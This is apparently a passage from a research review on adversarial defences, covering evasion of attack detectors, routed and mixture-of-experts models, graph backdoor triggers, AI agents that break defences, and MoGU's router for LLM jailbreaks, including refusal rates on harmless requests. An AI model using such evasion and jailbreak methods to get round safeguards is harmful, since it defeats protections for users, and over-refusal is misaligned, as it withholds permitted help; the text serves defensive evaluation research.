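The two MNIST detectors caught nearly every static attack, but an attacker who knew about them could evade them on every image with changes only 10% to 13% larger. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be 34% larger but were still invisible. Keeping the weights secret barely helped, because attacks computed on a copy of Grosse and colleagues' system succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended classifier.

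One detector used a statistical summary of the pixels that clearly separated attacked digits from clean ones on MNIST but showed no difference on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner traced the MNIST result to a quirk of the images: border pixels in clean digits are almost always exactly 0, and standard attacks change them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. A router can learn the same sort of shortcut, and a high score on static attacks doesn't rule that out.

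The re-test also shows that an adaptive attack can easily fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. One detector switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output varies. It caught 60% of the images in the first adaptive attack because the attack's objective was badly scaled for gradient descent. A better objective defeated the detector. If the researchers had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

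### The ensemble of class specialists

Abbasi and Gagné's class specialists should, in theory, be harder to attack. With ten classes, the generalist and ten specialists all have to vote for a label before the ensemble is confident in it. The generalist does not choose which specialists to consult, because an attack usually fools it too. Abbasi and Gagné expected that no single change to an input would fool all the relevant networks.

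Their tests used images that fooled a separate network, so the attacks were not tailored to the ensemble. For most of the images it misclassified, the ensemble's confidence was below 0.5, low enough to reject them.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an attack on all the relevant networks together. The researchers drew 100 MNIST test images at random, kept those that the ensemble classified correctly, and picked a random wrong class as the target for each. The attack succeeded on every image. All the networks that cover the target class voted for it, so the ensemble gave the wrong answer with its maximum confidence.

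The average change had a Euclidean length of 2.50, about what it takes to switch six pixels from black to white. The ensemble therefore forced the attacker to make changes 81.2% larger than a single network did. But for the 33 images whose target was a class often confused with the true one, the average was only 1.86, even though the specialists were designed around those confusions.

An attacker facing a hard router needs to fool only the router and one network. Adding more detectors may not help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* also combined three detectors on CIFAR-10, including one by Gong and colleagues and one by Metzen and colleagues, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Beating all three took a change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone, and people still could not see it. Attacks on one detector often worked on the others without adjustment. Of the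 images that beat Gong and colleagues' detector, 96% also beat one based on how typical an image's features are.

The same paper tested a form of the disagreement rule, which compares a network's outputs on an image and on simplified copies with fewer colours or smoothed pixels. In one static test by its developers, the rule separated clean from attacked images with 99.74% accuracy. The informed attacker beat it on every image. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images produced less disagreement than clean ones, with an average score of 0.168 against 0.225.

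Abbasi, Gagné and two co-authors replied in 2020 with *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*. They proved the limit on confidence that justifies their rejection threshold of 0.5. In an ensemble of M networks, a class that misses its full set of votes has fewer than M/2 + 1/2 of them. Each vote adds at most 1/M to the average probability, so the ensemble's confidence stays below

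0.5 + 1/(2M)

With 21 networks, the limit is 0.524. The proof leaves out the small probabilities that networks give to classes they did not vote for. More importantly, it doesn't cover the 2017 attack, which made the networks agree, because it applies only to images on which they disagree.

The reply includes tests against an attacker with full access, but only with two-step and ten-step variants of FGSM. An attack counted as successful if the system gave a wrong label with confidence above its threshold. On CIFAR-10, the ten-step attack succeeded on 93.93% of images for a single network, 45.78% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks and 34.20% for the specialists. Most of that improvement came simply from using several networks. Specialisation contributed more on MNIST, where the same attack succeeded on 66.84%, 48.62% and 13.63% of images respectively.

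The researchers tested the stronger C&W attack only with an attacker who didn't know the ensemble's weights. They used a second ensemble of the same design to create attacked versions of 100 MNIST images, then submitted these to the first ensemble, which rejected 74%. Some of the 26% it accepted were so distorted that a person might misread them too. Keeping the weights secret therefore gave this ensemble real protection, but the test doesn't refute the 2017 result, in which the attacker knew the weights.

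### What a robust detector would imply

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that the gap in difficulty between building a detector and building a robust classifier is smaller than it seems, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

The theorem treats the detector and its classifier as one system that returns either a label or a rejection. This system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such system one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same images at distance ε/2. Given an input z, it works as follows:

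1. Run the detector system on z. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search for any image within ε/2 of z that it doesn't reject, and use the label of that image.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

Suppose the detector system is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to get z. If the system accepts z, its label is correct, because z lies within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search will find an image the system accepts, because the system accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of z. The search may find some other image z′ first, but z′ is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x. Since the system accepted z′, its label for z′ must be correct. The new classifier is therefore right about every z within ε/2 of x.

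The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The new classifier is also at least as accurate on clean images as the detector system, but its search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network.

Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects z whenever some image within ε/2 of z gets a different label. If z lies within ε of x, some point lies within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels that point correctly. An accepted z has the same label as that point, so its label is also correct. However, this detector rejects many clean images, and its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

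The theorem provides a quick check on published claims. A reader can take the accuracy that a detector claims at ε and compare it with the best robust classifiers at ε/2. If a paper gives only error rates, a cautious estimate of the claimed accuracy is

1 − (false-alarm rate) − (miss rate) − (clean error)

Miller and colleagues (2019) report results that amount to at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. The best classifier that Tramèr could find had 30% robust accuracy at half that distance. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested an MNIST detector at a distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker with that budget could replace the digit with another one.

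Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any existing one. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two exceptions. It claimed 66% at 8/255, below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks.

The check also applies to RADAR, which appeared later. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, attacks beat its detectors at most 2% of the time on average with 5% false alarms, and one of the classifiers had a clean error of 7.6%. These figures would imply a classifier with about 85% robust accuracy at 8/255 (1 − 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.076), whereas the robust network in MixedNUTS scores 71%. This gap, like the success of attacks at smaller budgets, suggests that RADAR's tests missed something.

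A complete routed system always returns a label, so a reader can compare its claimed accuracy at ε with that of the best single networks at ε, without halving ε.

This doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, or that any of the 12 claims is false. A detector with such results might be a breakthrough in classification that its developers didn't notice. The theorem's classifier is too slow to be practical, so how suspicious a reader should be depends on whether a slow classifier could be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr thinks this unlikely with current methods, because a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation. Adversarially trained models already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but make errors on new ones.

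Results for certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled, the best classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the best detector had 32% at 16/255.

Limits on classifiers also apply to detectors when the attacker can make changes twice as large. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy scores at most 19% when the attacker can shift each feature by 0.06. A detector with 99% clean accuracy therefore scores at most 19% when the attacker can shift each feature by 0.12, even though the detector can reject inputs. The theorem requires a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attacks such as stickers placed on an object.

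### Why a hard switch can hide a weakness

A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust or because the gradient doesn't lead the attack to inputs the network gets wrong. Researchers call the second problem obfuscated gradients. It can arise when part of the system is not differentiable, when the output is random, or when a long chain of computation makes gradients vanish or explode.

A hard router is not differentiable at its threshold. Everywhere else, a small enough change to the image doesn't change the router's choice, so the gradient contains information about the chosen network but not the router. In the example at the start of this section, FGSM with a budget of 8 jumps straight from 0 to 8, skips every change that would fool the system, and fails. PGD starts in the region where the original model answers and may step across the threshold at 7. It then follows the specialist's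 gradient, which doesn't direct the attack back across the threshold if the specialist's loss is flat.

The same one-step attack succeeds with a budget of 6, so it does worse with the larger budget. This warning sign also appeared in RADAR's tests.

### Tests that a routed defence should pass

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that do extra optimisation for each input, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network. These defences are not routers, but they raise the same difficulty because their computation also changes with the input. Measured robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all nine, falling from 69.71% to 33.7% for one defence and from 51.02% to 3.7% for another. Four of the nine made an already robust network less robust, and the defences took between 2 and 518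 times as long to run as the network alone.

AID-purifier, by Hwang and colleagues (2021), comes closest to a routed system because it relies on a detector. It alters each image until the detector rates it as clean, then passes it to the classifier. The table gives accuracy under a static attack, which targets only the classifier, and an adaptive attack, which targets the complete system.

| Data | Classifier alone | With AID-purifier, static attack | With AID-purifier, adaptive attack |
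|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

On the CIFAR sets, the defence appears to add 7 to 9 points under the static attack but subtracts 5 to 6 points under the adaptive one. It does help on SVHN, but the classifier there was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training reaches more than 40%.

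Their recommendations carry over to routing with small changes. Together with the warning signs from systems discussed earlier, they suggest these tests:

1. **Attack the undefended original model.** Its accuracy should drop to almost zero. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty and the remaining results mean little.
2. **Transfer attacks from the parts.** Compute attacks on the original model, on each specialist and on unrelated public networks, and submit them to the whole system.
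3. **Use attacks that need no gradients.** A missing gradient at the switch does not stop Square Attack or RayS.
4. **Use gradients through the whole system.** Try several loss functions and restarts. Where the switch blocks the gradient, compute it on a smooth approximation, but measure success on the real system.
5. **Control any randomness.** Average over repeated runs, or fix the random choices.
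6. **Design an attack for this particular system, including its router.** It should do at least as much damage as the static attacks. If it does less, the attack needs more work.
7. **Vary the budget and the number of steps.** Accuracy should not rise when the attacker gets more of either.
8. **Combine the results image by image.** Count an image as correct only if the system survives every test on it, and compare the total with that of the most robust single network inside the system.

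The second test can overstate a defence's robustness because AutoAttack, by default, returns the clean image when it fails to fool a network. A developer who transfers its output from a robust network is therefore testing the defence mostly on clean images. One of the nine defences scored 60.9% on such a test. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred images that raised the loss as far as possible, including those that had not fooled the first network, the defence's accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the network it was meant to improve.

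No fixed set of attacks can replace the sixth test, because the most effective attack differed from one defence to the next. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence of a language-model agent, found that fixed tests often overstate protection for these agents too. It is also not enough for a paper to report an adaptive attack. As *AutoDojo* notes, researchers in 2020 broke thirteen image defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

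### AI agents that break defences

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time, and AI agents can now do part of this work. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures how well they do it. It contains 51 implementations of published image defences, taken from researchers' own code, and 24 tidier versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. In the benchmark's main summary, a defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered ones.

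The published version of July 2025 gives these success rates:

| Attacker | Course exercises | Researchers' own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns comes largely from messy code. In an earlier round of tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 research implementations running in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable, and completed a working one-step attack on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. When it failed to make a running defence differentiable, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious smooth substitute. The agent never found a remedy when gradients existed but didn't point in a useful direction.

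A hard router combines both obstacles, so one of these agents might fail against it even if the router adds no robustness. These scores also understate what agents can do now, because much stronger models have appeared since July 2025. *Claudini* (2026) reports that research agents discovered attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and it proposes using such agents to test defences automatically. That would make the sixth test on the list much less work to run, both for the developer of a routed system and for an attacker who has its code and weights.

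## Does a routed system beat one robust network of the same cost?

A developer who can train and run several networks could instead train and run one larger network, and larger networks tend to be more robust. A fair test therefore compares a routed system with a single adversarially trained network that has the same training data, number of weights and computation per input, under the same attack and attack budget.

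A routed system that stores several networks but runs one at a time has more weights than a single network with the same computation. Since one network usually can't match the system on both, the comparison needs two single networks, one matched on computation and one on weights. If the routed system beats only the network matched on computation, it has gained accuracy by using more memory, which may be acceptable on a server but not on a phone.

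### Counting memory and computation

Memory depends on the weights of every network in the system, including the router. The average computation per input is

C = C_router + f₁C₁ + f₂C₂ + …

where Cᵢ is the computation of network i and fᵢ is the share of inputs that it processes. With hard routing to complete networks, the shares add up to 1. In a blend, every share is 1.

For CIFAR images, a ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, or 45 MB at four bytes each. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it needs 0.54 billion operations per image, compared with 5.25 billion for a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the standard width.

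| System | Memory | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 MB | 0.54 billion |
| Hard routing to one of two ResNet-18s, very small router | 90 MB | 0.54 billion |
| The same, with a third ResNet-18 as the router | 135 MB | 1.08 billion |
| Nine ResNet-18s, always running | 405 MB | 4.86 billion |
| One WideResNet-28-10 | 146 MB | 5.25 billion |

A small router takes the least computation if it reads the image directly. If it reads the original model's features, that model has to run on every image, and each image sent to a separate specialist needs a second run. When the router flags 1% of images, the second runs add only 1% to the average computation. But if an attacker floods the service with images that the router flags, computation nearly doubles, and the developer needs enough hardware for that case.

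Nine ResNet-18s need about as much computation as one WideResNet-28-10 and nearly three times the memory. The WideResNet is therefore a fairer baseline for a nine-network blend than a single ResNet-18 is.

### The strongest single networks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks defended image networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the list in July 2026, the newest network on it dated from 2024. The table compares the leading single networks with MixedNUTS, the blend described earlier.

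| Data and maximum-norm budget | Strongest single network | Clean | Under attack | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-10, Bunzel ranks a different network first, a WideResNet-94-16 modified after training by a method called MeanSparse. Bunzel reports 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack for this network, while RobustBench lists 73.10%, probably because a later attack found more errors.

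Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from training data. A WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data in 2020 had 57.14% accuracy under attack. The same architecture reached 66.10% in 2021 with generated images, and 70.69% in 2023 with images from a better generator. A small 18-layer network trained with generated images reached 58.50%, above the much larger network from 2020.

Increasing the network's size helped less for the computation it added. With the 2023 training method, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.31% accuracy under attack, and the WideResNet-70-16 scored 3.4 points higher with about seven times the computation. The top CIFAR-10 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which studies how robustness grows with model size and generated data. According to the summary in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial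 Robustness* (2025), this growth levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images within the budget also fool people.

These figures matter for routing because a difference in the amount of training data can make either a routed system or a single network appear better. The 2023 WideResNet-28-10 has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both are higher than Divided We Fall's figures, even though Divided We Fall was tested against weaker attacks. But the WideResNet was trained on generated images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one network instead of nine.

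RobustBench's tables include two kinds of mixed system, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing. Neither uses a specialist trained on stored attacks. The benchmark accepts only defences that give the same output every time, generally have non-zero gradients and do no optimisation at test time. A hard router could satisfy all three rules and still misdirect AutoAttack, because the router's gradients don't reflect the switch between networks.

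On each of the three data sets, a blend has the highest clean accuracy of the defended systems. Bunzel measures how far each robust network's clean accuracy falls below that of the best undefended network. The smallest gap on CIFAR-10 is 4.27 points. Bunzel attributes this gap to MixedNUTS, but it corresponds to adaptive smoothing's clean accuracy of 95.23%.

If all errors count equally, MixedNUTS makes fewer errors than the strongest single network when attacks make up less than about 27% of inputs on CIFAR-10, 71% on ImageNet and 90% on CIFAR-100. However, the ordinary network inside MixedNUTS, used alone, makes even fewer errors when attacks make up less than about 5%, 7% and 17% of inputs, respectively.

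None of these comparisons is between systems that use the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS runs a ResNet-152 and a WideResNet-70-16 on every image. A developer could instead use the extra computation for a larger robust network. A WideResNet-94-16 takes about 36% more computation than a WideResNet-70-16.

### Routing inside one network

A sparse mixture of experts routes inputs within one network instead of between complete networks. One or more layers exist in several versions, called experts, and a small router selects one or a few of them for each input. Adding experts adds weights but hardly any computation, as long as the number of active experts stays the same. The experts normally all train on the same kinds of input, and the network learns how to divide inputs among them, so they are not specialists in particular attacks. Results from these networks still provide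 evidence on whether routing itself improves robustness.

AdvMoE, from Chen and colleagues, has two experts in each convolutional layer, and each expert uses half of the layer's channels. A convolutional layer's computation is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so halving both cuts it to about a quarter. The mixture can be compared with a full-width network, which has about as many weights, and with a half-width network, which needs about as much computation.

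Ordinary adversarial training worked badly for the mixture. With a ResNet-18 as the base, it scored 45.57% under PGD on CIFAR-10, below the half-width network's 48.12%. To find out why, Chen and colleagues first trained only the routers adversarially, keeping the other weights from non-adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 37.64%. Of the attacks on such a system, 76.27% failed to change which experts were chosen, but more than half of those still produced a wrong label. A stable router therefore does little good if the experts are not robust.

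Training the remaining weights adversarially improved accuracy further, but it made the routers easier to fool again. AdvMoE therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the experts fixed, attack the whole system on one batch of images, and update the routers.
2. Keep the routers fixed, attack the whole system on another batch, and update the experts.

Each round needs two attacks, so training takes about twice as much computation. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

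| Base and version | Operations per image | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full width | 0.54 billion | 82.99% | 50.13% | 44.72% |
| ResNet-18, half width | 0.14 billion | 80.18% | 48.12% | 42.24% |
| ResNet-18, AdvMoE | 0.15 billion | 80.15% | 51.83% | 45.13% |
| WideResNet-28-10, full width | 5.25 billion | 83.54% | 51.75% | 45.13% |
| WideResNet-28-10, half width | 1.31 billion | 82.24% | 50.66% | 44.14% |
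| WideResNet-28-10, AdvMoE | 1.75 billion | 84.32% | 55.73% | 45.89% |

Under AutoAttack, AdvMoE beats the half-width networks by 2.9 and 1.8 points, although its WideResNet version uses a third more computation than the half-width one. It roughly matches the full-width networks with at most a third of their computation. On CIFAR-100, it also beats the half-width networks, by 1.2 to 1.3 points, and scores 0.1 to 0.2 points above the full-width ones.

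PGD overstates AdvMoE's advantage. The WideResNet version leads the full-width network by 4 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under AutoAttack, so PGD probably missed more errors in the routed network than in the full-width one. Even under PGD, AdvMoE scored below the full-width network in 3 of 12 combinations of data and architecture, including a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 (39.97% against 44.52%).

Better data and training can matter far more than routing. The best single WideResNet-28-10 in RobustBench's tables scores 67.73% under AutoAttack, more than 21 points above AdvMoE's WideResNet-28-10. It isn't clear whether AdvMoE would keep its small lead over a single network if both used the best available training.

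### Blending two mixtures

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines hard routing with blending. The basic mixture contains four ResNet-18s and a one-layer router that runs only the highest-ranked one. Ordinary adversarial training of this mixture was unstable. Clean accuracy fell by more than 20 points between epochs 80 and 90 because the router began sending attacked images to a network that had received little robust training.

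Their remedy is to train the runner-up as well. The loss is

(mixture's loss on attacked images) + β · (change in the second-ranked network's output under attack)

If an attack pushes an image to the second-ranked network, that network is then more likely to withstand the attack. Zhang and colleagues blend this robust mixture with an ordinary one, with a weight of 0.7 on the robust one. In joint training, they alternate between the loss above and the blend's ordinary loss on clean images.

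The table shows the blend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The last three columns differ in which part of the system the attack targeted.

| Training | Clean | Whole blend | Robust mixture only | Ordinary mixture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 89.81% | 33.64% | 34.20% | 14.34% |
| Joint | 92.29% | 54.55% | 51.13% | 45.55% |

Zhang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 54.55% for the jointly trained blend. But attacks on the ordinary mixture alone reduce the blend's accuracy to 45.55%, so its true robust accuracy is at most that. Joint training still helped a great deal, since the separately trained blend falls to 14.34% on the same test.

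Their undefended mixture shows that a hard router can make an attack much less effective. PGD on the whole mixture left an accuracy of 52.54%, but when PGD targeted the networks and treated the router's choice as fixed, accuracy fell to 3.11%. Replacing the hard choice with a weighted average, to give PGD a usable gradient, lowered accuracy under the whole-mixture attack only to 46.02%.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare the blend with a single ordinary network. The blend stores eight ResNet-18s and runs two of them per image, using about 360 MB and 1.08 billion operations. One ResNet-18 in RobustBench's tables scores 85.71% on clean images and 52.48% under attack, with half the computation and an eighth of the memory. The blend is 6.6 points better on clean images and at least 6.9 points worse under attack. The WideResNet-28-10 from 2023 matches the blend's clean accuracy and is more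 than 20 points better under attack. It needs less than half the memory but about five times the computation, and it was trained on more data.

Increasing the robust mixture from three to five expert networks raised clean accuracy from 75.85% to 79.77% and accuracy under PGD from 69.03% to 70.00%, with almost no extra computation.

### Load balancing and single experts

A mixture gains little from extra experts if its router sends images to only a few of them. An expert that happens to do well early in training receives more images, improves faster and is chosen even more often. This is called routing collapse, and developers usually add a load-balancing term to the loss to prevent it.

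Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, tested two such terms on CIFAR-100. They replaced individual blocks or layers of a ResNet with several experts and a router, then trained the whole network on PGD attacks. Their entropy loss uses the average weight Pᵢ that the router gives to expert i over a batch:

L = P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + … + P_N ln P_N

With four experts, L is 0 if one expert gets all the weight and −1.39 if all four get equal weight, so minimising it spreads the images across the experts. The alternative, switch loss, also penalises uneven use of the experts.

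Routing still collapsed under switch loss, sending most images to one or a few experts. Entropy loss kept several experts active during adversarial training and generally gave higher accuracy under PGD and AutoPGD, the PGD variant used in AutoAttack. The best versions ran two experts per image and were more accurate than the ordinary ResNet under attack, without losing clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, the mixtures were hardly more robust than the ResNet.

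Pavlitska and colleagues also switched off the router and sent every image to the same expert. This reduces the mixture to a network of the original size, which allows a comparison with an equal number of weights and equal computation. For the networks trained with entropy loss, no single expert matched the full mixture on clean images, as would be expected if the experts had specialised.

With switch loss, some single experts were more robust than the full mixture in three of the five mixtures. The best reached about 25% accuracy under PGD, up to 7.5 points above the ordinary ResNet-18. The router was therefore sending attacked images to worse experts than it could have chosen. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that collapse concentrated adversarial training on a few experts. The result is convincing only if the attack targeted each single expert directly, because an attack computed on the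 full mixture would be weaker when transferred to one expert.

Even if the result holds, it is better evidence for training a mixture and keeping one expert than for routing at test time. Training one network better may also help more. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, a single 18-layer network trained with generated images scores 28.88% under the stronger AutoAttack.

### Which comparisons favour routing?

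AdvMoE provides the best evidence for routing. It is somewhat more robust than single networks that use similar computation, and about as robust as single networks that use similar memory but much more computation. This helps when computation is limited. However, AdvMoE has no frozen original model and no attack specialists, so its results may not carry over to a second defence layer.

Blends are better when clean accuracy matters most, especially on CIFAR-100, but they run two large networks. Single networks have the highest accuracy under attack on all three image sets. In the closest test of the second-layer design at nearly equal cost, Rando and colleagues found that a single network with one head trained on mixed data withstood more of the attacks than two heads and a detector.

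None of these studies compares a complete second layer with single networks that match it in both computation and number of weights. A suitable test could use two WideResNet-28-10s, one ordinary and one specialist, with a small router. This system could be compared with a single adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, which needs the same computation, and with a WideResNet-28-14, which has about twice as many weights. All of them would train on the same real and generated images, and the attacks would target each complete system as well as its parts.

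## Has the design been tried outside image classification?

Researchers have tried parts of the design on graphs and language models, but none of the systems below trains a second network to correctly answer inputs that attack a frozen first network. The graph systems train their specialists to differ from one another and don't use generated attacks. The language systems mostly refuse or switch to a weaker model when they suspect an attack, so their safety depends almost entirely on the router.

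### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as research papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node using its own features and those of its neighbours, so an attacker can change a node's label by altering its surroundings. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) presents a defence against three kinds of attack. Edge attacks add or delete edges, and injection attacks add fake nodes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants small patterns called triggers in the training graph and gives the nodes next to them a chosen label. If the attacker later attaches a trigger to another node, the network gives that node the same label.

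Their system, RGMoE, is a sparse mixture of 48 small graph networks. It has no frozen original model, and it trains on a graph that the attacker may already have altered. In an ordinary mixture, Feng and colleagues found that about 20% of the experts resisted a backdoor attack, but the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to robust experts. RGMoE deals with both problems:

1. Train the experts and the router together, with a penalty when two experts rely on the same neighbours of a node.
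2. Measure how much the experts disagree about each node, and flag the nodes whose disagreement is more than one standard deviation above the mean.
3. Fine-tune the router alone. For a flagged node, the target is the experts' average prediction, optionally with the originally predicted class marked down. Other labelled nodes keep their labels.

Suppose 40 experts follow a trigger and give the attacker's class a probability of 0.9, while the other eight give the true class 0.9. With two classes, the average is 0.77 for the attacker's class and 0.23 for the true one. Multiplying the attacker's 0.77 by 0.2 and rescaling raises the true class to 0.60, so the router learns to favour the eight experts that disagree with the majority. This works only if those eight are right, and disagreement alone doesn't show that they are. Unlike the disagreement rules for images, this rule applies only during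 training. At test time, the router takes the node and its neighbours as input.

The table shows how often a backdoor attack called DPGBA succeeded on four graphs.

| Version | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 77.8% | 82.2% | 77.3% | 97.6% |
| Diverse experts, random routing | 61.2% | 25.3% | 76.1% | 2.0% |
| New router, no diversity penalty | 75.4% | 82.0% | 6.3% | 90.9% |
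| Both | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The system needs both additions on Cora and Pubmed, but on OGB-Arxiv, the largest graph, diverse experts are nearly enough even with random routing. Across three backdoor attacks and all four graphs, the attack success rate fell from between 90% and 100% on an undefended network to at most 3.2%. RIGBD, a defence built only for backdoors, kept the rate below 6% in 11 of these 12 tests, but 49.8% of attacks succeeded in the other.

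RGMoE helps much less against edge attacks. When the attacker altered 10% of the edges in OGB-Arxiv, RGMoE classified 39.9% of nodes correctly, compared with 37.6% for the best rival. An undefended network scored 34.5%, down from 64.5% on the clean graph. On Cora, a simpler defence that reduces the influence of unusual neighbours scored 66.9%, compared with 64.9% for RGMoE. Feng and colleagues used existing attacks and report none designed against the router. An attacker who fooled nearly all the experts in the same way would leave little disagreement to detect.

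### Network traffic

*A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, 2026) reports results for a hybrid defence in intrusion detection, where a system classifies network traffic as harmless or malicious. The defence combines adversarial training with training on records that contain random noise. It raised accuracy from 26.49% to 96.57% under FGSM and from 49.61% to 89.20% under C&W. The abstract describes no router, so the result supports training on attacks but provides no evidence about a second layer.

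Standard image attacks are also a doubtful test here, because most altered pixels still make a valid image but many altered traffic records describe impossible traffic. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review, notes that traffic features depend on one another and have fixed types and ranges. FGSM does not account for this. It can turn a yes-or-no feature into a fraction, and could change the average packet size without changing the number of packets or the total bytes. A simple validity check would catch such records without a trained detector.

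A real attacker has to change the traffic itself and keep the malicious part working. They can add padding, delays or extra connections, but often cannot remove the packets that carry out the intrusion. These limits rule out many changes, but McCarthy (2023) still caused misclassifications with attacks that preserved the traffic's function. In a routed system, a detector trained on FGSM records may learn to recognise impossible values, score almost perfectly in tests, and miss attackers who send valid traffic.

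*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) avoids invalid records by altering only the pattern of connections in its training data, not each connection's features. It also uses no router.

Accuracy can be misleading too, because one class often makes up most of the traffic. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) filters out unusual inputs, smooths the rest and takes a vote among six classifiers. Under FGSM, this defence was 84.5% accurate, compared with 72.0% for an undefended neural network. But an undefended support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, scored 86.5%. The support vector machine's accuracy, precision and F1 score are exactly those of a classifier that gives every input the most common label, so a system that detected nothing would have been more accurate than the defence.

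### MoGU: blending a helpful and a cautious model

In language models, the closest counterpart to an attacked image is a jailbreak, a prompt written to obtain harmful help that the model would normally refuse. *MoGU* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) blends two variants of one model, both trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights frozen. The helpful variant learns to comply with malicious instructions, and the cautious variant learns to refuse harmless ones. Both habits are extreme, so the router has to determine when each is appropriate.

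A small router in every layer reads the model's internal state h and computes two weights between 0 and 1, which need not add up to 1. The layer's blended output is

w_helpful(h) · o_helpful + w_cautious(h) · o_cautious

where each o is one variant's output. The router trains on 300 harmless and 300 malicious instructions, none of which contains a jailbreak. Its loss rewards suitable responses and also pushes the weights directly towards 1 and 0 for harmless instructions, or 0 and 1 for malicious ones. Without this second part, the average attack success rate on the model Vicuna rose from 2.36% to 33.36%.

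MoGU controls only the first five tokens (words or word fragments) of a response, because a response that begins with a refusal usually stays harmless. The base model writes the rest. This saves time, but MoGU can't guard against a response that starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later.

The successor, *MoGU V2* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025), puts routers only in the second half of the layers, where harmful and harmless instructions are easier to tell apart. It also adjusts part of the model's attention mechanism while training the routers. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this cuts the added parameters from 273 million to 141 million. The table gives the paper's comparison. Attack success is averaged over two sets of plain malicious instructions and five kinds of jailbreak, and the refusal rates come from 800 harmless instructions.

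| Model | Attack success, undefended | MoGU | MoGU V2 | Harmless requests refused, undefended | MoGU | MoGU V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.21% | 0.43% | 0.64% | 17.88% | 21.38% | 14.00% |
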